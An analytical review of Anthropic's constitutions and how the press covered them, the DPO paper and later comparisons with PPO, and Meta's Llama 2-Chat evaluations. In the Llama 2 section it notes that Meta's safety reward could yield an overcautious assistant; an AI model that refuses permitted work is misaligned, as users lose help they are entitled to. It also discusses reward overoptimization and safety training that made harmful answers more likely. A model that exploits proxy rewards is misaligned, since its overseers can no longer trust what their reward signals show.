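### The 2023 coverage: rules that Claude obeys

Several journalists misunderstood when Anthropic uses the constitution. Anthropic explains in the post that it uses the principles "in two places during the training process". This training makes some answers more likely than others in the finished model, which doesn't look up the principles before replying.

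Nellis (2023) wrote for Reuters, in *Alphabet-backed Anthropic outlines the moral values behind its AI bot*, that Claude has a set of written moral values "to read and learn from as it makes decisions" about how to respond. VentureBeat described principles that Claude "must follow when interacting with users". The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* said the model can respond freely as long as it "obeys the laws". An opinion column in Newsday, published before Anthropic disclosed the principles, said that an AI model "continuously" critiques the chatbot's answers. These descriptions suggest that the principles bind the model and that a harmful answer would be a malfunction. But some harmful answers are to be expected, because the model follows the principles as a trained tendency.

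Neither Reuters nor VentureBeat mentioned the human labels for helpfulness. Nellis's contrast with other chatbots is still accurate, because it covers only feedback on what "might be harmful or offensive", which Anthropic had replaced. VentureBeat credited Claude's reliability to its constitution "and its ability to learn from human feedback", so its readers could tell that some human feedback was used.

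Other outlets contrasted Claude and ChatGPT more sharply. The Decoder listed Anthropic's reasons "not to use" RLHF, although the constitutional process itself begins with an RLHF model. The Newsday column said that Claude has "much less human oversight than ChatGPT". If oversight means human labels, the paper kept too many for this claim to have much support. Bai and colleagues also write that their ultimate goal is to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. ForkLog's *Anthropic unveils ‘constitutional AI’ for responsible AI design* relayed The Verge's description that the chatbot itself "largely" manages the work of rating outputs, which is vague but allows for some human involvement.

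Headlines went furthest in presenting the principles as something Claude has. D'Cruze (2023), in *AI with morals*, attributed morals to the system outright. Wired's headline, "A Radical Plan to Make AI Good, Not Evil", was also ambitious, but it described only an intention. Anthropic had encouraged the idea that Claude has the principles. When it asked what "values" a language model might have, it put the word in quotation marks, but it dropped them in its answer.

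The constitution itself fits badly with such headlines. One principle favors the response least likely to imply that the model has "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", and another favors responses that avoid implying "any desire or emotion". Anthropic was thus training Claude not to claim the kind of inner life that a headline about morals suggests. (It wasn't consistent about this, since a third principle prefers answers which show that the AI's "preferences prioritize the good of humanity".)

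The press did report caveats about the constitution. VentureBeat repeated that it was unfinished and that constitutions are no panacea, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic didn't consider the approach perfect.

### The 2026 constitution and the gap it admits

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay, written mainly for Claude to learn from, that explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss had already got Claude Opus 4.5, then newly released, to reproduce a long document about its own values. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The leak is good evidence that the model had absorbed the text, but it doesn't show that the model acts on it.

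Anthropic is much franker about that difference than it was in 2023. The new document, *Claude's Constitution*, calls AI training "still far from perfect" and warns that a given version of Claude "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views". Anthropic expects that parts of Claude's character and conduct will probably not fit the document's description, because its methods are "imperfect and imprecise". In the launch post, Anthropic asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind and adds that methods that work now might fail as models become more capable.

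These caveats also affect what Anthropic asks of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to rank not undermining human oversight above being ethical, because it says training may go wrong. If it does, the model's ethical judgment may be faulty, and people need to be able to correct it. For the same reason, Anthropic wants Claude to respect oversight even if Claude doesn't accept the argument for it.

Some of Anthropic's claims still lack published support. It states flatly that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and refers readers to its system cards (the reports it publishes with each model) for cases where behavior and intention diverge. It says it has "come to believe" that reasons generalize better than bare rules, but the launch post contains no experiment comparing them. Anthropic found in 2023 that long, specific principles generalized worse. This doesn't refute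 the belief, since a long explanation is different from a long rule, but it makes a comparison more desirable. Anthropic also says that Claude now uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, but doesn't disclose how much human feedback it still uses in training.

Press coverage was uneven on that last point. Nolan wrote in Fortune (*Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026) that Claude uses the principles to revise its responses during training "rather than relying solely on human feedback". The word "solely" corrects the mistake in the 2023 post. A day later, Çıtak (*Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles*, 2026) repeated the mistake, describing a system that trains Claude on ethical principles "rather than human feedback".

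Nolan's article in Fortune described what Anthropic wants Claude to be and discussed at length the possibility that Claude is conscious, but it omitted the warning that training may fall short. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* also covered consciousness, but it quoted Anthropic's promise to be open about behavior that "comes apart from our vision". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reported that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, but Anthropic's launch post makes only the general point that rules can be applied badly in situations nobody anticipated.

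Journalists were more careful this time about whether Claude holds the values in the document. Axios put "good" in quotation marks in its headline, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* attributes the claims about training to Anthropic, writes that the text "supposedly" gives Claude the knowledge to act well, and objects that humanizing language could harm users who already see chatbots as conscious. A commentary in Lawfare compares the document to a screenwriter's "character bible", an account of who someone is "supposed to be". Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (October 2026) accurately describes it as "meant to instill" good judgment. Sibarium's contrast with "hard-coding" a list of rules is less accurate, because Anthropic had trained Claude on the 2023 principles too.

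## The direct preference optimization paper: a simpler method tested on small models

Anthropic replaced the people who judged harm but kept the preference model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues removed both and trained the language model with only a loss on preference pairs, which takes a few lines of code. In their abstract, they call the method "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and claim that it works as well as or better than existing methods.

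The claims about simplicity have mostly held up. The claim about quality is based on three tasks and models of at most 6 billion parameters. For one of those tasks, the team had no working PPO model to compare with. When other researchers later tuned PPO carefully, it usually beat DPO.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF, which for one prompt $x$ fits under a single average:

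$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first step is to find the model that makes this as large as possible. Earlier researchers had already worked out the answer:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

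The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to 1. To see why nothing can beat it, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

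In the earlier example, the reference model writes two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. With β at 1, the factors are $e^{1.5} = 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which gives the 73% mixture that scored highest. Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO avoids this calculation by generating responses and adjusting the model gradually.

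Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels. In the example, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is 1.12 less than the original reward, so they still differ by exactly 1.

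Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The direct preference optimization loss is calculated from the probabilities that two language models give to responses already in the dataset. Training therefore needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't have to generate responses.

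### In what sense a language model is "secretly a reward model"

The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is a fair description of the mathematics. Given a language model $\pi$, a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a value of $\beta$, anyone can compute $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a response and treat it as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that using this form involves no loss of generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function matches exactly one reward of this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Two rewards that differ only by such a term predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model.

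The subtitle uses "reward" in a technical, algebraic sense and doesn't imply that the model contains knowledge of what people value. A model with no preference training is also "secretly a reward model" in this sense, but if it serves as its own reference, it gives every response a reward of zero. The reward becomes meaningful only after training on preference data, and then it reflects the raters' choices, including their mistakes. It also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, as ordinary RLHF does.

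### The loss measures only a gap

A small calculation with β set to 0.1 shows a property of the loss that later caused trouble. The log-ratios compare a response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means the response is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, −1 means it is 37% as likely, and −4 means it is about 2% as likely.

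| | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Gap times β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred response rises | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Both responses fall | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The last two rows have the same loss, even though in the last row the model has become much less likely to write the answer people preferred. Probabilities must sum to 1, so some other response must have become more likely, and the loss does not depend on which one.

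Rafailov and colleagues correctly write in the introduction that the training step raises the *relative* log probability of preferred responses. Later they explain that the gradient makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. That is true of the two parts of the gradient taken separately, but both act on the same parameters, so their combined effect can make the preferred response less likely.

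The gradient also gives each pair a weight, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident in the correct ranking. The team considered this weight important. A simpler baseline without it, which raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, failed on harder tasks and answered one Reddit post by repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

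### Three experiments, and one without a working PPO model

| Task | Model | Who labeled the preferences | Who judged the results | Opponent representing PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2-large, 0.8 billion parameters | A sentiment classifier | The same classifier | PPO, including a version given the true reward |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | GPT-J, 6 billion | People | GPT-4, with a human check | PPO on the same starting model |
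| One-turn dialogue (Anthropic) | Pythia, 2.8 billion | People | GPT-4 | The best of 128 responses |

In the film-review task, the model received the first few words of a review and had to continue it positively. The team generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave 150,000 pairs. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, the team could measure it exactly and plot it against the KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

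This is strong evidence that DPO optimizes efficiently, but it also shows that PPO, as the team ran it, optimized poorly. For a given divergence, no model can get more true reward than the one that maximizes this objective. PPO with the true reward was trained on the same objective, so a perfect optimizer would have at least matched DPO. PPO fell well short of that even after the team had normalized the rewards and tuned the settings further. The result supports the abstract's claim that DPO "exceeds" PPO at controlling sentiment for this task and this implementation of PPO.

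On the Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO was also less sensitive to the sampling temperature, while PPO could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model at high temperatures. On news articles, DPO won only 36% of the time and PPO won 26%.

Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. They compared DPO with PPO 272 times. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 64%, but it should be a little wider because the team assigned two people to each pair. The two raters agreed only 65% of the time.

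The check also complicates the team's choice of the conciseness wording for the GPT-4 judge. On individual pairs, GPT-4's choice matched the human choice slightly more often with the simpler instructions (70% of the time, against 67%). PPO narrowly won under those simpler instructions. "Matches or improves" is a reasonable summary of this experiment, but "clearly better" would have overstated the result.

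The abstract's claim about dialogue is stronger than the evidence for it. The dialogue data came from Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia model. As "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", they instead generated 128 responses to each query and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

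DPO did about as well as this or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method to beat the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. But the abstract's last sentence compares DPO with "PPO-based RLHF" and claims that DPO matches or improves response quality in dialogue, while the paper contains no dialogue comparison with a PPO model that worked. Only the body of the paper discloses the substitution. Rafailov and colleagues were more cautious in their abstract for a 2023 workshop. They made no claim about dialogue, and on sentiment they claimed only that DPO "matches or exceeds" RLHF.

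No people checked GPT-4's judgments of the dialogue results, and an example in the paper's appendix shows that these could be wrong. The question was "what is 7 plus 2", and the response people had supposedly preferred was "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose 11 as the "direct and accurate" answer. The team pointed out this mistake.

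### Stable, lightweight and almost untuned

The claim that DPO is lightweight has held up best. PPO generates and scores responses throughout training, and also trains an extra network to predict future rewards. DPO does none of this. Rafailov and colleagues published no training times, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the difference. In its PPO runs, generating responses took more than 95% of the training time, and a standard run lasted 60 hours. Generating more responses at once cut that to 12 hours but lowered average performance by 0.6 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-training methods, puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of DPO.

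"Little tuning" was true of the original experiments. The team used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. They wrote that they did not meaningfully tune it for summaries, so DPO's result there might have been better. But the right value seems to vary a lot with the setting. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates, and settled on a β of 0.01, a fiftieth of the value the DPO team used for summaries. This was still much less work than tuning PPO, which also required them to choose batch sizes, numbers of passes over the data and several implementation details.

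"Stable" is harder to assess because it can mean either that training doesn't collapse or that output quality holds steady. DPO rarely collapses the way a badly configured PPO run does, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with better training stability. In the dialogue experiment, its win rate stayed fairly steady during training. But steady progress on the loss doesn't guarantee steady quality, and in later experiments quality sometimes peaked early and then declined.

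### What the authors left open

Rafailov and colleagues list their limitations in a paragraph of the discussion, mostly as questions. They ask how well DPO generalizes to new kinds of input, compared with learning from an explicit reward model, and whether it can use prompts that have no preference labels, as PPO does. They also ask whether DPO suffers from overoptimization, and whether a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training may have been an example. They add that they tested no models above 6 billion parameters, and that the wording of the instructions given to GPT-4 affected the win rates.

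The abstract contains none of these conditions, but the introduction includes the model size in the same sentence as the claim that DPO is "at least as effective as existing methods".

The worry about model size turned out to be the least serious. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, an open model built on Llama 2, and with the best preference dataset they tried, its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 61.0. The worries about generalization and overoptimization were justified.

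### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why, by their account, the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. They suspected that academics were running PPO badly.

Their programming experiments support this. They trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and counted how many problems it solved within five attempts. In the iterative version of DPO in the table, the model generates new programs and the tests are used to sort them into good and bad.

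| Training | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, basic setup | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

With the basic setup, DPO did far better than PPO. Xu and colleagues reversed this result by normalizing PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each response was, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training. The same table therefore supports the DPO paper's claim that PPO is difficult to use, but undermines the conclusion that DPO gives better models.

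On CodeContest, a harder set, ordinary DPO solved no problems and wrote many meaningless code snippets. Supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2%, and PPO solved 22.4%. But these are poor tests of learning from human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the programs and could hardly be wrong.

The dialogue test is closer to the original claim, since it used the same Anthropic data with a larger model, Llama 2 7B. In a direct comparison, which the DPO paper lacked, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's 42% of the time, preferred DPO's 30% of the time and called the rest ties. But the two methods did almost equally well against the dataset's preferred responses, with DPO winning 55% of those comparisons and PPO 57%.

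Xu and colleagues also found that DPO is sensitive to differences between the preference data and what the model itself would write. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B, already tuned on general instructions, on SafeRLHF, a set of safety and helpfulness comparisons whose responses came from elsewhere. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. The comparison is a bit unfair to DPO, because Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the model to imitate the preferred responses if the data come from another model. When Xu and colleagues did something similar, DPO's safety rate rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%.

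Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO, so the abstract's claim that PPO won "in all cases" is slightly overstated. But iterative DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On this task it also needs a reward model to label fresh responses from the language model, so it loses most of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained TÜLU 2 13B with both methods on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for each, and averaged the scores over their benchmarks. PPO came out ahead on all five, but by only 0.7 points on average:

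| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's largest gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score dropped to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

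The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A team with a fixed budget that uses DPO on poor data would probably gain more from better data than from switching to PPO. On the Anthropic data, the two methods scored almost the same on these benchmarks, although PPO had won the GPT-4 evaluation by Xu and colleagues. The two evaluations measure different things, and the base models also differed. The claim that DPO "matches" PPO in dialogue is therefore defensible, but the claim that it "improves" on PPO has little support once PPO works properly.

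Later summaries have blurred these results in both directions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that, according to Ivison and colleagues, DPO can match PPO when the preference data are of high quality. The figures from Ivison and colleagues point the other way, since PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other. Ivison and colleagues may have added to the confusion by writing at one point that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3 8B. This is evidently a slip, because their table puts PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1.

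In October 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* argued that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary to get the most out of a model, and supported this with a table in which PPO beats DPO 42 to 30, with 28 ties. Xu and colleagues published those numbers in 2024, so the table adds no new evidence. The conclusion is also too strong for a single comparison of 7-billion-parameter models.

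### Overoptimization without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured overoptimization in ordinary RLHF by using a fixed reward model in place of human raters and training a second reward model to imitate it. They then tracked how the fixed model's score changed as they optimized a language model against the second one.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might have hoped that it would escape the problem. Two of its authors, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, joined a new team to find out. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with slightly different losses, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of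 β for each. As the models moved further from the reference model, GPT-4's preference for their summaries first rose and then fell. A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for ordinary RLHF also fitted these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is quality, measured here by win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants to be fitted. When $b$ is positive, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for this exact form.

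When β was low and the models could move far from the reference, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it, and with IPO it showed little or none. The problem may be milder at the sizes companies use, but the team lacked the resources to test bigger models.

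Penalizing long responses didn't solve the problem, although DPO is known to exaggerate raters' preference for length. More awkwardly for the original paper's subtitle, there was little or no relation between how often a DPO model's implicit reward picked the response people had preferred and how good the model's own summaries were.

The team's explanation is that preference data cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write, and the loss depends only on the responses in that data. Suppose one rater prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability, even if it almost never writes either and nearly always produces a third response that no rater saw.

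Xu and colleagues make a similar argument and explain why PPO is better protected. PPO applies the KL penalty to the responses the model writes during training, which penalizes drift towards strange responses, while DPO trains only on the pairs in the dataset. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

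### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The limitations paragraph of the DPO paper does not mention the case in the last row of the worked example, where both answers lose probability. Several teams soon noticed this in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can be harmful.

The first experiments used about the simplest training possible, a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" at worst from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten runs. That was harmless, because the probability moved mainly to variants such as "yes". But training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and one of the words that gained most was "Yes".

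Their explanation is based on how a language model represents words. It stores each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on this pair pushes the model in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes much of the negative meaning the two words share, and the remaining direction can easily favor a word that means the opposite. The risk is greater when the model represents the two responses more similarly.

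The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards harmful answers. They prevented this by removing the pairs whose responses were most alike by their own measure of similarity, which worked better than the more usual remedy of also training the model to imitate the preferred responses.

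The preferred responses can become less probable even as the model improves. Rafailov and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the reference model has usually just been trained to imitate those responses, so any movement away from it tends to make them less likely on average. In their experiments, summaries got better at first as the preferred responses lost probability, and got worse only past a certain point. The result depends on which responses become more likely instead. The DPO loss doesn't measure that, so a developer has to read or test the model's own answers.

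### A popular method and an outdated comparison

NeurIPS chose Rafailov and colleagues' paper for an oral presentation in 2023. According to Ivison and colleagues, DPO was widely popular among developers of open models by mid-2024 because it was easy to implement and use. They list TÜLU 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with it. This adoption supported the claim in the abstract that had the best evidence, which was that DPO is simpler than existing methods. Small teams that would have struggled to get PPO working could now train on preferences, and most of them lost little in quality by using DPO instead.

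DPO did not make reinforcement learning obsolete. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both recommended PPO for those with the resources to run it, and in 2026 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* still recommends it if the preference data have poor coverage or the model needs to explore beyond them. For most other users it recommends SimPO, a later variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

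*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still relies on the original comparison. It states that empirical evaluations "have suggested that PPO exhibits suboptimal performance compared to DPO", but the only source it cites for this is the 2023 paper, which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and used a stand-in for PPO in dialogue. By then, results in which a tuned PPO outperformed DPO had been public for about eighteen months.

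## Llama 2-Chat: a possible substitute for closed models, and how that was measured

Two months after the DPO paper, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models trained with reward models, reinforcement learning and more than a million human comparisons. In their abstract, Touvron and colleagues write that Llama 2-Chat does better than open-source chat models on most of the benchmarks they tested and that, based on their human evaluations of helpfulness and safety, it "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models".

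The comparison with open models is well supported. The claim that Llama 2-Chat could substitute for closed models holds for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, except for writing code. It doesn't extend to GPT-4, which scores far higher in Meta's own benchmark table. The safety part of the claim depends on the judgments of raters who were applying Meta's rules.

### How Meta trained it

For supervised fine-tuning, the team's results improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from public datasets with 27,540 produced by its own annotators. It then collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or close to a tie. The team kept switching to its newest models to generate these answers, because a reward model quickly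 loses accuracy on text unlike its training data.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two goals conflict. A response that refused to help sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. One that explained how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness.

The team also changed the usual reward-model loss so that it took account of how strongly the annotator felt:

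$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is large for clear preferences and zero for near ties. When the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, which is the loss for equal scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In one test, the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

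Most of the reinforcement learning was rejection sampling. The language model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. This is close to FeedME, the method behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with a reward model in place of the human raters. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for this step, and the smaller models learned from those answers. The third version became worse at rhyming, apparently because it had learned only from the previous version's answers, and the team fixed this by adding the best answers from earlier versions. The team used PPO only towards the end, on top of rejection sampling.

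During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. This rule could produce an overcautious assistant because it ignored the helpfulness score on prompts tagged as risky, though the safety model's training on some helpfulness comparisons somewhat offsets this.

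### A near tie with ChatGPT

Touvron and colleagues measured helpfulness by comparing the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT on 1,917 single prompts and 2,256 longer conversations. Three annotators compared each pair of answers side by side and judged which was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". They used a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Almost a third of the comparisons were ties, so the result sounds quite different depending on how one reports it:

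| Measure | Llama 2-Chat 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 36% | 32.5% |
| Wins or ties | 67.5% | 64% |
| Wins after dropping ties | 52.6% | 47.4% |

Llama 2-Chat was at least as good as ChatGPT on two-thirds of prompts, but the reverse was true on nearly as many, so the team's descriptions, "competitive" and "on par", are fair. If the prompts were a random sample of what people ask, the 95% confidence interval for Llama 2-Chat's lead would be about 1 to 6 percentage points.

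The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, affected the win rate by more than that lead. Meta gave both models the system prompt it had written for Llama 2-Chat. When it repeated the test without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single prompts. Meta reported the 36% figure as its main result and put the results of the second test in an appendix.

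When the team also used GPT-4 as a judge, it preferred the latest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with human raters, even when ties were excluded. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Meta's own reward models had favored Llama 2-Chat by an even larger margin, as the team expected.

The annotators often disagreed. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness, and was towards the low end for the comparison with ChatGPT. This is partly because good answers of similar quality are hard to rank. But random disagreement also moves results towards an even split, so a near tie between two models is weaker evidence than it seems that they are equally good.

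### The missing programming prompts

Touvron and colleagues list four weaknesses of this evaluation right after the results. Four thousand prompts can't cover real use. The set contained no prompts about coding or reasoning. Annotators judged only the last answer in a conversation, not the experience of completing a task. Ratings are also subjective, so other prompts or instructions could give different results.

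The second weakness matters most, because the base model was much weaker at programming than at anything else the team compared. These are scores for Llama 2 before any chat training, beside figures published by OpenAI for GPT-3.5 (the basis of ChatGPT) and GPT-4:

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
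| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

On the first two tests, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are nearly level, which agrees with the human evaluation. On the third, Llama 2 solves fewer than two-thirds as many problems. A set of prompts with a realistic share of programming would probably have put ChatGPT ahead. (The caveat isn't quite right about reasoning. One of the sample prompts in the appendix asks the model to show how it worked out that 39 jelly beans remain in a jar.)

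The win rate also doesn't show how truthful the models are. On factual questions, annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's answers, but the team noticed that in some cases both models were right and the annotators simply liked Llama 2-Chat's style. The team warns that these results don't show how often either model's answers contain made-up information. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, ChatGPT's answers were both true and informative 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the largest Llama 2-Chat.

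The abstract's claim is therefore true under conditions it leaves out. The abstract hedges with "may" and mentions the human evaluations, but "closed-source models" is a broad category. In their introduction, Touvron and colleagues give ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as examples of closed products that open models had not been able to replace, yet they didn't test Claude. The closed models in their human evaluation were ChatGPT and a chat version of Google's PaLM, and Llama 2-Chat beat the PaLM model easily. In the conclusion, which far fewer people will read than the abstract, they concede that their models "still lag behind other models like GPT-4".

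The claim about open models needs no such qualifications. The smallest Llama 2-Chat beat MPT-7B-chat, an open model of the same size, on 60% of prompts. The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon, two open models of about its size. However, Meta didn't release that version because it hadn't had time to test its safety sufficiently.

### Safety by Meta's own rules

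For the safety evaluation, Meta used 1,351 single prompts and 623 conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. The topics were crime, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues show most of the rates only in charts.

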